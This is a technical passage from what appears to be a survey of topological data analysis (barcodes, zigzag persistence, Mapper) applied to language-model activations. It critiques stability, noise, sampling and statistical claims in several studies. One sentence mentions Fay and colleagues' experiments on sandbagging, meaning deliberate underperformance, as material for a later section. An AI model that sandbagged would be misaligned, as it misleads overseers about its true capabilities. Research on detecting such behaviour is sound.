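A detector based on barcodes is useful only if a barcode stays roughly the same when the activations change slightly, or when the researcher draws different prompts from the same source. Mathematicians have proved guarantees of both kinds, but these guarantees are much weaker than they first appear for point clouds with thousands of coordinates. Computing loops also takes much more computation than computing clusters.

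### The stability theorem

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved the original stability theorem in 2007. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) gives the version for Vietoris–Rips barcodes, extending an earlier result for finite clouds. If the points of a cloud move and no pairwise distance changes by more than δ, every bar longer than 2δ survives, and each of its endpoints moves by at most δ. Bars of length 2δ or less may appear or vanish.

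The proof starts from the fact that points within ε of one another in the old cloud are within ε + δ of one another in the new cloud. Every edge and triangle of the old complex at scale ε is therefore in the new complex at scale ε + δ, and the same holds with the clouds swapped. If a loop is open in the old cloud from ε to beyond ε + 2δ, it must be open in the new cloud at ε + δ, because any triangles that filled it there would also fill it in the old complex at ε + 2δ.

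The loop of the unit square has a bar from 1 to 1.414. If no distance changes by more than 0.1, the bar begins between 0.9 and 1.1 and ends between 1.314 and 1.514. If distances can change by 0.21, just over half the bar's length, the loop may disappear. No tighter bound holds in general, because moving two points from a distance of 1 to 1 + δ lengthens their H0 bar by exactly δ.

The theorem covers the endpoints of bars, but not every number calculated from them. The mean death of the H0 bars also moves by at most δ. Total persistence is less stable, because small changes in n − 1 bars can add up. The number of H1 bars has no such limit, because a tiny movement of the points can create many very short ones. Fay and colleagues call persistent homology "provably robust to noise", yet the number of H1 bars is one of the two features that most influence their classifier.

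A single stray point can also greatly distort the result, because δ is the largest change in any distance, not the average. The loop in the twelve-point ring described earlier lost much of its persistence when a point was added at the centre.

### Noise in thousands of coordinates

Small changes in every coordinate can move a point a long way. If each coordinate of each point receives independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise moves a point in d dimensions by about σ√d. With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, so noise with σ = 0.05 moves each point by about 3.2. For points on a circle of radius 1, that is more than three times the radius.

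Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, calculate the effect on distances. If two points are originally r apart, their average squared distance after the noise is

r² + 2dσ²

The noise is almost entirely perpendicular to the line between the points, so by Pythagoras's theorem it adds a term to their squared distance. In 4,096 dimensions this term is 0.82 for σ = 0.01 and 20.5 for σ = 0.05. Because it is the same for every pair, neighbours on the ring and points on opposite sides of it end up at similar distances.

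Adding the same amount to all squared distances leaves their order unchanged, so the same edges and triangles appear in the same sequence, but at larger scales. For twelve evenly spaced points, the loop's bar, which ran from 0.52 to √3, now runs from √(0.27 + 2dσ²) to √(3 + 2dσ²).

| σ | Added to each squared distance | Birth | Death | Length | Death ÷ birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 1.21 | 3.35 |
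| 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.95 | 0.91 | 1.87 |
| 0.02 | 3.28 | 1.88 | 2.51 | 0.62 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 20.5 | 4.55 | 4.85 | 0.29 | 1.06 |

More points on the ring would hardly help. At σ = 0.05, they would lower the birth to √20.5 ≈ 4.53 at best, for a ratio of 1.07.

These figures use average distances, but real distances vary around the average. Damrich and colleagues give the variance of a squared distance as 8σ²(dσ² + r²). The standard deviation is about 0.5 at σ = 0.05 and about 1.9 at σ = 0.1. The second value is close to the gap of 2.7 between the squared distances at which the loop is born and dies. Edges across the ring then start to appear as early as edges along it, and the variation hides the loop.

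These results are consistent with the stability theorem. At σ = 0.05 the distance between neighbours has grown from 0.52 to 4.55, so δ is at least 4, and the theorem allows any bar shorter than 8 to vanish. The theorem limits the effect of small changes in distance, but noise that is small in each coordinate can change distances a lot.

The problem starts well below 4,096 dimensions. Damrich and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1 and added noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. In 50 dimensions, ordinary distances stopped revealing the loop at about σ = 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, this happened at about 30 dimensions. In both cases the noise adds about 4 to each squared distance. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.022 adds the same amount.

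*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the number of points stays fixed and the number of noisy coordinates grows, all pairwise distances approach σ√(2d), as if the points were the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Loops keep a bounded length while the scales at which they die keep growing, so their relative length tends to zero. The H0 bars all approach the same length, σ√(2d), so their mean measures the amount of noise and contains almost no information about clusters.

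Unlike these models, activations have no measurement error, because a language model run twice on the same prompt normally computes the same activations. The noise is instead variation unrelated to the question under study, such as differences in topic and wording between prompts. This variation is correlated across coordinates and larger in some than in others. On average, it still adds twice its total variance, summed over all coordinates, to each squared distance. A loop is therefore visible only if its squared radius is not too small compared with that total. No theorem establishes whether this is true of a given model and layer, so researchers would have to measure it.

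### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to discard most of the dimensions before computing distances. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud varies most and keeps the first few. *Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026), a method for changing a model's behaviour, reduces 4,096 coordinates to 32 this way to make persistent homology computationally feasible. However, the number of coordinates affects only the calculation of distances, and the later steps depend on the number of points. The better reason to use PCA is to reduce noise. If the 32 directions were unrelated to the noise, noise with σ = 0.05 would add 0.16 to each squared distance instead of 20.5. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, including variance from noise, so it retains more noise than that. It will also discard a loop that is small compared with other variation.

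Hiraoka and colleagues study a variant of PCA that also rescales each retained direction to the same size. They prove that the error in the bars' positions stays bounded as the dimension grows, but not that the method recovers the true positions. The method also requires knowing the true dimension of the shape. Damrich and colleagues tested both kinds of PCA and found no consistent benefit from rescaling. Keeping too many directions left noise in the data, and keeping too few damaged the shape.

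Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing the distances themselves. They join each point to its k nearest neighbours and then imagine a walker who moves at random along these edges. One of their measures, effective resistance, depends on the average number of steps from one point to another and back:

(steps from i to j + steps from j to i) / (sum of the number of edges at every point)

They subtract a correction from this, because in large graphs the raw value depends almost entirely on how many neighbours the two points have. Another measure, diffusion distance, compares where walkers starting from each of the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

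These "spectral" distances work because most nearest neighbours can stay the same even when noise makes all distances similar. A few wrong edges have little effect, since a random walk averages over many routes. The length of the shortest route is more sensitive to wrong edges, because a single edge across the ring shortens it for many pairs of points.

Damrich and colleagues scored each method by the gap between the longest bar and the next longest, as a share of the longest. They set the score to zero if no bar's death was at least 1.25 times its birth. On a noisy circle in 50 dimensions, spectral distances still scored high at noise levels well above those where ordinary distances had dropped to zero. They also did best on most of the other test shapes. In later tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, spectral distances worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as ordinary distances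 before they also failed. They also scored highest on six gene-activity datasets with known circular patterns.

The comparison used the settings that worked best for each method on each dataset, and a researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't identify those settings. On a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, effective resistance did no better than ordinary distances, and diffusion distance did worse, until the sample was denser. Some long bars in the gene data also belonged to implausible loops. Damrich and colleagues have no proof that spectral distances overcome the problem. They suggest applying the method to neural network activations in future work, but the bars would no longer measure ordinary distances between activations, so the results would not be comparable with earlier barcodes.

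### How many points a barcode needs

Even without noise, a sample gives only an approximate barcode of the shape it comes from. Chazal, Glisse, Labruère and Michel calculated the size of this error in *Convergence Rates for Persistence Diagram Estimation in Topological Data Analysis* (2014). They assume independent points that lie exactly on the shape, and a probability of at least a·rᵇ that a point falls within a small distance r of any given place on it. The exponent b acts as the shape's intrinsic dimension, 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface. The expected error in the bars' endpoints is then at most a constant times

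(log n / n)^(1/b)

where n is the number of points. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better on every shape of this kind.

The table gives the value of the formula for three sample sizes. The constant depends on the shape, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Number of points | b = 2 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.094 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 4,096 | 0.045 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
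| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

At b = 10, going from 750 points to 4,096 reduces the bound by only 14%. Halving the bound again would take about 8 million points, whereas at b = 2 it would take about 19,500. Higher-dimensional shapes need more points because they have more space to cover. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube into cells half as wide gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, but cells a tenth as wide number 10 billion, and a sample of 4,096 points leaves almost all of those empty.

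Fay and colleagues cite this kind of result to support working with samples. It shows that barcodes approach the correct one as samples grow, but it doesn't show that 4,096 activations are enough. A study can still find a real difference between two groups of activations with samples far too small to reveal the true shape of either. That difference may come from how densely the points are packed rather than from clusters or holes.

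Such comparisons also need equal sample sizes. The distance from a point to its near neighbours and the mean death of the H0 bars both shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−1/b), where n is the sample size. Doubling the sample reduces both by about 29% when b = 2 and 7% when b = 10, even though the model is unchanged. A study with twice as many true statements as false ones should reduce the larger group to the size of the smaller one before comparing barcodes.

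### Deciding whether a bar is real

Every random cloud produces some loops, so researchers need to tell which bars reflect the underlying shape. In *Confidence Sets for Persistence Diagrams*, Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2014) look for a number c such that, with 95% probability, no endpoint is wrong by more than c. If that bound holds, sampling error alone cannot explain a bar longer than 2c, by the reasoning of the stability theorem.

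One way to estimate c uses only the sample. The researcher draws many smaller subsamples and measures how far the furthest point of the full sample lies from each one. The estimate of c is twice the distance that only 5% of the subsamples exceed. If the subsamples leave large gaps in the sample, the sample probably leaves large gaps in the shape. Gaps are large in high dimensions, and the estimate of c grows with them. In the ring with σ = 0.05, even the nearest points are about 4.5 apart, so a bar of length 0.29 cannot pass.

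Bobrowski and Skraba (2023), in *A Universal Null-Distribution for Topological Data Analysis*, instead ask how long a bar would be by chance. They use the ratio of death to birth. In a wide range of simulated and real clouds, the ratios of the chance loops followed the same distribution after a simple adjustment, whatever the dimension of the cloud and however its points were distributed. They conjecture that this is a general law. For Vietoris–Rips barcodes it gives each bar a p-value, the probability that a chance loop would have a ratio at least as large:

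p = exp(−0.56 · ln(ratio) / g)

Here g is the geometric mean of ln(ratio) over all H1 bars in the barcode. Suppose g = 0.049, so a typical loop dies at 1.05 times the scale of its birth. A bar with a ratio of 1.5 then has p = 0.009, and a bar with a ratio of 2 has p = 0.0003. If the barcode has 100 bars, a standard correction for testing all of them lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005, so of these two bars only the one with a ratio of 2 passes. The ring's bar at σ = 0.05 has a ratio of 1.06 and p ≈ 0.49, so it can't be distinguished from chance.

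The test does not apply to H0, because those bars are born at zero and their death-to-birth ratio is undefined. A significant loop may also be unrelated to truth. To test whether barcodes differ between true and false statements, a researcher can shuffle the labels many times, recompute the two groups' barcodes each time, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

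### Overlapping subsamples are not independent

A study usually has one cloud per group, and so only one barcode, which is not enough to show how much the result would vary. To estimate this variation, researchers often draw many subsamples from the cloud and compute a barcode for each. Fay and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations for each of two classes, from a set of just over 62,000. That makes 524,288 draws, so each activation appears more than eight times on average. If the classes were equal in size, two subsamples from the same class would share about 540 activations.

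As a simpler case, suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, draws 64 subsamples of 500, and calculates the average of some quantity in each. Any two of these averages have a correlation of 0.5, because each subsample contains half the prompts. A test that treats the 64 averages as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of 5.7. Drawing more subsamples would make the result look more certain even though it adds no new prompts. Barcode statistics have the same problem.

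Overlap also affects classifiers. If a researcher draws all the subsamples before dividing them into training and test sets, many activations will be in both sets. Dividing the prompts first and drawing subsamples within each part prevents this. The same issue comes up in Fay and colleagues' experiments on sandbagging, which a later section covers.

Malhotra and colleagues handle the problem better in their study of fine-tuning. They also draw 64 subsamples at each stage of training, but they average the 64 sets of barcode statistics into a single observation. To test whether three training objectives affect the barcodes differently, they shuffle the objective labels among whole training runs. With one run per objective, every shuffle gives the same total difference, so no result could be significant. They therefore repeat the training with three random seeds, which gives nine runs for each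 of three models.

Nine runs can form three groups of three in 280 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. This limit realistically reflects how much evidence nine runs can provide, and taking 64 overlapping subsamples from each run doesn't change it. All the runs use the same 750 prompts, so the test cannot show whether the result would hold for other prompts.

### The cost of finding loops

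A cloud of n points has n(n − 1)/2 possible edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triangles, so the number of possible triangles grows with the cube of n.

| Cloud | Points | Edges | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-token prompt | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A 100-token answer | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| The prompts of Malhotra and colleagues | 750 | 280,875 | 70 million |
| One sample of Fay and colleagues | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion |

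The standard algorithm finds loops by reducing a matrix. The matrix has a row for each edge and a column for each triangle, both in order of appearance, and a 1 wherever an edge belongs to a triangle. The algorithm works through the columns from left to right. If a column has the same latest edge as an earlier column, the algorithm adds the earlier column to it modulo 2, so edges in both columns cancel. It repeats this until the column is empty or no earlier column has the same latest edge. Each nonempty column in the reduced matrix represents a loop that is born when the column's latest edge appears and dies when its triangle appears.

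Let the corners of the unit square be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. The sides 12, 23, 34 and 41 appear at scale 1. The diagonals 13 and 24 appear at scale √2, as do all four triangles.

| Triangle | Its edges | Columns added | Edges left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 12, 23, 13 | None | 12, 23, 13 | Edge 13 starts a loop that dies at once |
| 134 | 34, 41, 13 | 123 | 12, 23, 34, 41 | Edge 41 starts a loop at 1, which dies at √2 |
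| 124 | 12, 41, 24 | None | 12, 41, 24 | Edge 24 starts a loop that dies at once |
| 234 | 23, 34, 24 | 124, then the reduced 134 | None | No loop |

The second row is the square's H1 bar. There are 11.4 billion columns, one per triangle, so just listing each triangle's three edges would take about 137 gigabytes at four bytes per edge. Damrich and colleagues give a worst-case running time for finding loops that grows with the sixth power of the number of points, so twice as many points could take 64 times as long.

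Actual running times are usually far shorter, thanks to software such as Ripser, which Bauer described in *Ripser* (2021). It solves an equivalent problem with one column per edge instead of one per triangle, which reduces 11.4 billion columns to 8.4 million. It skips the edges of the minimum spanning tree, because an edge that merges two components cannot start a loop. It also computes column entries from the distances as needed, instead of storing the whole matrix.

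Another shortcut uses pairs like those in the first and third rows of the table, in which an edge and a triangle appear at the same scale and cancel without any additions. In most clouds the great majority of pairs are like this, and Ripser finds them immediately. It can also stop once some point is within range of all the others, because no loop can persist beyond that scale. Fay and colleagues used Ripser++, a version that runs much of the work on a graphics processor.

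### Clusters, probes and changing graphs

Computing H0 requires only a minimum spanning tree, with no triangles or matrix reduction. For 4,096 points, building the tree takes about 17 million simple steps once the distances are known. Computing the distances takes more work, because there are 8.4 million pairs of points with 4,096 coordinates each, which requires 34 billion multiplications.

A linear probe needs one multiplication per coordinate, which makes 4,096 for one activation and 17 million for all 4,096 activations. Computing the distances alone takes about 2,000 times as many multiplications as applying a probe to the same cloud. This difference matters less than its size suggests because running the language model takes far more computation. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, while the 4,950 distances within a 100-token answer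 take only 20 million in total. For small clouds, the running time becomes noticeable mainly when a method computes barcodes for hundreds of attention heads. The section on attention graphs gives measured running times.

*Computing Zigzag Persistence on Graphs in Near-Linear Time* (Dey and Hou, 2021) gives algorithms for zigzag persistence whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of edges added or removed. Joining each of 4,096 points to its 15 nearest neighbours takes at most 61,440 edges, so replacing every edge at each of 32 layers involves about 4 million additions and removals. The algorithms are fast because they handle only graphs, which have no filled triangles. As a result, even a small ring of edges remains a loop, and tracking holes that triangles can fill requires slower methods.

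Subsampling is the most common way to save time. Using half the points cuts the number of triangles to an eighth, and 64 samples of 4,096 points contain about a fiftieth as many triangles as a single cloud of 62,000. But averaging the 64 barcodes reduces only their random variation. Each barcode still reflects the wider spacing between points in a smaller sample, so the average does not approach the barcode of the full cloud.

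Choosing the points carefully gives a stronger guarantee than choosing them at random. If every point of the full cloud is within r of a chosen point, the stability theorem limits the error in each endpoint of a bar to 2r. But in a noisy high-dimensional cloud, r is almost as large as the distances between points.

### The matrix-multiplication bound

Milosavljević, Morozov and Skraba showed in 2011 that persistent homology, including the zigzag form, can be computed in at most about N^ω steps, where N is the number of points, edges, triangles and other pieces. This is a better worst-case bound than the standard algorithm provides. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, meaning that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations when n is very large.

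In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. The calculations behind most barcodes, including those of Guérand and Nguyen, instead use the two-element field, which contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the proof to every field, including the two-element field, for which the previous bound was 2.371339. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) gives a simplified proof that also covers every field.

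In November OpenAI released a proof, formalized in the proof checker Lean, that 9/4 is also the lower limit. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this result too holds over every field, and that its computer-checked version concerns programs that add, subtract and multiply. By that proof, the exponent in the bound for persistent homology is exactly 9/4, and faster matrix multiplication of this kind cannot lower it. The proof does not rule out a faster algorithm for barcodes that works in some other way.

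For 4,096 points with all their edges and triangles, the new exponent reduces N^ω from about 7 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²², a factor of 17. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that many operations would still take more than a year. The bound leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous for the theoretically fastest algorithms, so neither figure predicts a real running time. Maier expects no change in practical matrix multiplication. We have even less reason to expect one for barcodes, because Ripser gets its speed from avoiding large matrix products, and computing H0 doesn't require them.

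## Measurements of whole activation spaces

Several research groups have measured the shape of a model's activations without targeting particular facts. They collect activations from ordinary text, such as film reviews or Wikipedia sentences, and record how many loops the resulting point cloud has and how those loops change across layers or during training. This can show where and when the structure of a model's representations changes. The results are harder to connect with knowledge because the researchers do not label the points as true or false, or as known or unknown.

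### Following loops from layer to layer

An ordinary barcode describes one layer. Comparing the barcodes of two layers can mislead, because both may show one loop even when the two loops run through entirely different prompts. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses zigzag persistence to follow individual loops through a model's layers. Each point is the last-token activation of one prompt, so every prompt has one point per layer.

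At each layer, they connect every prompt to its k nearest neighbours and fill every triangle whose three edges are present, and the higher-dimensional equivalents. They vary the layer number instead of a distance threshold, so a loop is born at the layer where it appears and dies at the layer where it is gone.

A prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer, so edges disappear as well as appear. Zigzag persistence therefore adds a step between consecutive layers that contains only the edges and triangles they share. A loop carries over to the next layer if it survives in this step and is still unfilled in the next layer.

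Suppose the edges AB, BC, CD and DA connect four prompts in a loop at layer 1. Layer 2 has the same edges, so the loop persists. At layer 3, A and C also become neighbours. The new edge completes the triangles ABC and ACD, which fill the loop and end it, so its bar runs from layer 1 to layer 3. The loop would also have died if layer 3 had lost the edge DA. If the loop had broken up just as four other prompts formed a new one, the number of loops would have stayed at one, but zigzag persistence would have recorded a death and a birth.

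A loop can persist when the prompts that form it change. If five prompts form the ring ABCDE, and A and C are also neighbours, the triangle ABC is filled in and the shorter ring ACDE surrounds the same hole. The loop then remains even if B moves away.

Gardinazzi and colleagues summarise the result with inter-layer persistence, also known as persistence similarity. For two layers, it is the share of the first layer's loops that also exist at the second and at every layer in between. If layer 10 has 1,000 loops and 300 of them last through layer 15, the value is 0.3. They get one number per layer by averaging over all the other layers, weighting each by its distance in layers raised to a power α. Setting α = −1 emphasises short-lived loops by giving nearby layers the most weight, while α = 2 favours distant layers and therefore long-lived loops.

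### Four phases across depth

They applied the method to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. The prompts came from film reviews, the Pile (a broad mixture of texts), mathematical problems and computer code. They took 8,000 prompts of each kind and averaged the results over 16 subsets of 500. They set k to 4 because this gave the most holes.

The number of loops means little by itself. If each of 500 prompts connects to its four nearest neighbours, the graph has between 1,000 and 2,000 edges. By the formula of edges minus points plus components, it has at least 501 independent cycles before triangles fill any of them. How long the loops survive is more informative, and here Gardinazzi and colleagues distinguish four phases:

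- In the early layers many loops form and soon vanish, so prompts are changing neighbours quickly.
- Loops born in the middle layers are the most likely to last.
- After the middle, fewer short-lived loops form and many of the older ones remain. Inter-layer persistence with α = −1 reaches a plateau.
- In the last two or three layers births rise sharply and persistence drops, probably because the model is preparing its output.

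The same pattern appeared in all four models and in three larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters. It was also similar for all four kinds of text, although code differed somewhat in the middle layers.

The averaging may produce part of the middle peak in long-lived loops. Suppose a tenth of the loops were replaced with new ones at every layer, with no phases. With α = 2, the average would still be about 0.30 at layer 16 and only 0.11 at layers 1 and 32, because the end layers are compared with more distant layers. With α = −1, the values would be much closer, at 0.66 and 0.57, and symmetrical about the middle. The averaging therefore can't explain why the measured curve stays high through the second half of the model.

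Gardinazzi and colleagues also shuffled the words within each film-review prompt. This lowered inter-layer persistence in the second half of Llama 3, so the stability of those layers depends partly on coherent text. But shuffling destroys grammar and meaning together, so the test cannot separate their effects from each other or from those of factual recall.

### Removing the stable layers

If prompts mostly keep their neighbours through a run of layers, the model may not need those layers. Gardinazzi and colleagues first removed five adjacent layers at a time and tested the models on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions. Removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. Removing layers after the middle reduced it only a little, and removing layers near the end reduced it more.

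They then turned this into a pruning rule that removes every layer whose inter-layer persistence for short-lived loops is within 10% of the maximum. The rule removed between 8 and 11 layers, depending on the model. For comparison, they removed the same number of layers using two existing methods that directly measure how similar activations are at different layers. These two methods removed the same layers as each other. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the full model, after zigzag pruning, and after similarity pruning.

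| Model | Layers removed (zigzag; similarity) | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20–27; 21–28 | 45.7; 37.4; 44.0 | 58.5; 44.7; 42.8 | 74.4; 68.7; 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | 20–28; 20–28 | 65.1; 53.4; 53.4 | 61.4; 41.6; 41.6 | 77.1; 70.0; 70.0 |
| Mistral | 20–29; 19–28 | 62.4; 53.2; 38.2 | 62.8; 36.7; 34.5 | 77.4; 66.5; 63.8 |
| Pythia | 19–29; 18–28 | not tested | 49.7; 31.4; 35.0 | 63.3; 55.7; 58.1 |

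Zigzag pruning did better in five of these eleven comparisons and worse in three, with three ties. On three other benchmarks, it did better three times and worse four times, with three ties. Gardinazzi and colleagues call the results comparable, which seems right.

The individual score differences between zigzag and similarity pruning are weak evidence about topology, because the two selections never differ by more than one layer. In Mistral, zigzag pruning removed layer 29 and kept layer 19, while similarity pruning did the reverse. That swap accounts for the whole 15-point difference on MMLU. In Llama 2, a similar swap lowered zigzag pruning's score by nearly 7 points.

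MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, so it is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of stored knowledge. Llama 3 lost almost 12 points on it, so layers in which the prompts keep their neighbours evidently still help the model answer such questions.

### Loops inside single sentences

While Gardinazzi and colleagues found thousands of loops in transformers, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, found very few. The results are compatible because the clouds are different. Fitz and colleagues computed a Vietoris–Rips barcode for each sentence, using its tokens as the points. They summarised the holes in a score called perforation:

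perforation = H₁ log 2 + H₂ log 3 + H₃ log 5 + …

H₁ is the number of loops, H₂ is the number of enclosed cavities, and later terms count holes in higher dimensions. Each count is multiplied by the logarithm of the next prime number, starting with 2. For example, two loops and one cavity give a score of 2 × 0.693 + 1.099 = 2.485. The original counts can be recovered from this score because e raised to this power is 12, which factors into primes only as 2 × 2 × 3. The paper plots averages over many sentences, from which the counts can't be recovered this way.

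They first trained separate LSTMs on English, German and Japanese. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They measured 2,000 sentences at each stage. Perforation in the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens. If all the holes were loops, a score of 15 would mean about 22 of them. Perforation in the input vectors fell from the mid-teens to near zero.

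LSTMs trained on random sequences of words did not develop these holes, even when the words had their natural frequencies. Fitz and colleagues suggest that perforation could be used to detect natural language. But a model trained on random words has almost nothing to learn beyond their frequencies, so the lack of holes may only reflect how little it learned.

In Pythia transformers with 70 and 160 million parameters, perforation fell early in training, and in the smaller model it then stayed below 2. Random text made no lasting difference in the larger model, but this was not the same test, because the Pythia models had been trained on natural text and only read the random sentences. In a convolutional network, which has sparser connections between tokens, perforation reached 3 to 6 in the middle layers. Fitz and colleagues conclude that the full connectivity of transformers removes the holes.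 However, the LSTMs and the Pythia models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of connectivity.

Perforation also doesn't account for how long each hole lasts, and the stability theorem does not limit how much the number of loops can change. Still, the low scores suggest that H1 may be of little use to detectors built on the tokens of a single prompt, at least in transformers as small as these.

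### Changes during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues studied when the shape of a cloud changes as a model learns new behaviour. They fine-tuned TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3-mini 3.8B and Mistral 7B on replies that people had preferred as helpful, as harmless, or as either. Phi-3-mini had already learned to follow instructions, while the other three had only been pretrained. They computed barcodes at each checkpoint from last-token activations, mainly for 250 harmful prompts.

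They measured the speed of change as the distance between the H1 barcodes of consecutive checkpoints, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one set of bars into the other. They saved a checkpoint every five steps for about the first 50 steps. The speed rose and then fell, peaking at steps 15–20 in Gemma and at steps 5–10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral.

To check that the change was concentrated early, they shuffled the checkpoints many times and recalculated the share of movement in the first third. The real order gave a significantly higher share in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and objective, all except Gemma trained for helpfulness.

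The cloud's average position, total variance and mean distance between points also changed quickly during the early burst of topological change. In Gemma, these simpler measures had settled by about step 35, while the H1 speed stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence of continuing reorganisation that simple statistics miss. Noise could also explain the higher H1 speed, because small movements of the points alter many short H1 bars. Comparing the barcodes of two subsamples from the same checkpoint would give a rough estimate of this effect.

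The evidence that the three objectives produce different shapes is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The differences at the end of training are often large, but they come from one run per objective in each model, so they could be ordinary variation between runs. The repeated runs cover only the early burst, where the objectives showed no detectable difference (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998).

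The three models without instruction training continued to refuse only 2–3% of harmful prompts while their activations changed. Their next-token probabilities also shifted, and the topological peak came at the same checkpoint as this shift or one earlier, so the steady refusal rate does not show that topology revealed a change long before it reached the output.

### Would random points do the same?

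As a control, Malhotra and colleagues generated random points from a Gaussian distribution, with the same sample size and number of dimensions as the activations. The random cloud had about 238 loops, and its H0 bars had a persistent entropy of about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. Each sample of 160 points has 159 finite H0 bars, so the highest possible entropy is ln 159, which is also about 5.07. The random cloud's bars were therefore almost equal in length, as the theory of high-dimensional noise predicts, and the bars of the real clouds were not far from equal.

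Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, report a pattern that needs the same kind of control. Their paper compares human memory with sentence embeddings, which are vectors from models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. In an exploratory analysis, they drew samples of 1,000 points from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and counted components and loops at ten distance thresholds. At thresholds below 0.7, every point was isolated. There were 788 components at 0.9 and only one by 1.2. The number of loops peaked at 1.0, averaging 534.

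They describe the loops as consistent with a hierarchy of themes in natural language. But random points should show the same rise and fall in the number of loops. At small thresholds there are too few edges to close a ring, and at large ones triangles fill every ring, so most loops exist in between. *Random geometric complexes* (2009) proves that the number of loops among random points is largest at the scales where components start joining into one large component. The survey *Topology of random geometric complexes* (2014) adds that, for points in a bounded region, the loops vanish at about the scale where the whole cloud becomes connected.

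The location of the peak is therefore not evidence of themes. The count of 534 loops might be evidence if a suitable random cloud had far fewer or far more, but Barman and colleagues report no such comparison. The random points would need to vary by the same amounts in the same directions as the embeddings, whose variance is concentrated in about 16 effective dimensions. The thresholds are also coarse, with none between 1.0 and 1.2, so the true peak could lie on either side of 1.0.

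### Mapper graphs

Mapper is a different topological method that lets a researcher see which points make up each part of a shape. It summarises a cloud as a graph in four steps:

1. Give every point a number, called its lens value, such as the length of its vector.
2. Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals.
3. Cluster the points within each interval and draw one node per cluster.
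4. Connect two nodes if their clusters share any points.

For points on a circle, with height as the lens and three overlapping intervals, the bottom and top intervals each contain one arc, while the middle interval contains separate arcs on the left and right. These arcs become four nodes connected in a ring, so the graph preserves the hole. A variant called Ball Mapper needs no lens. It covers the cloud with balls of a fixed radius and connects any two balls that share points.

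A Mapper graph depends on the lens, the intervals and the clustering method. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Mapper*, leave loops out of their analysis because small ones can be artifacts. They use language models to suggest what the tokens in a node have in common, then make small changes to the sentences and check whether the suggestion stays similar. They note that a suggestion can pass this check and still be wrong.

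*TopoAct* (2019) applied Mapper to 81,857 token activations at each of BERT's 12 layers. One branch of the graph ran from marine words such as "sea" to cooking words such as "oil" in "olive oil". *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) applied Mapper to a model fine-tuned to recognise offensive text. The regions of the graph matched the model's predictions, even for texts on which human annotators disagreed. Such a graph can show how a model sorts its inputs, but not whether the sorting is correct.

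More recent work applies Mapper to features from sparse autoencoders. These networks approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that raw weights or activations gave limited insight, but that a graph of features from GPT-2 small grouped related expressions. One path in the graph went from "attributed to" and "associated with" to "connect" and "link".

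Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, used Ball Mapper on the features of Gemma 2 2B. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the early layers and more clearly separated in the later ones. One node at the border between food and animals contained sugar, honey and bee. Searching for "fox" led to features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour.

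These graphs show more about content than a barcode does, but that content comes from feature descriptions, which language models wrote based on the tokens that activate each feature. These descriptions can be wrong. In a comment on the GPT-2 work, one of its contributors said that a large group of features respond to the previous token and that most of them had misleading descriptions. The examples also show only associations, so a node that contains honey and bee does not show that the model has stored the fact that bees make honey.

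### Shape without content

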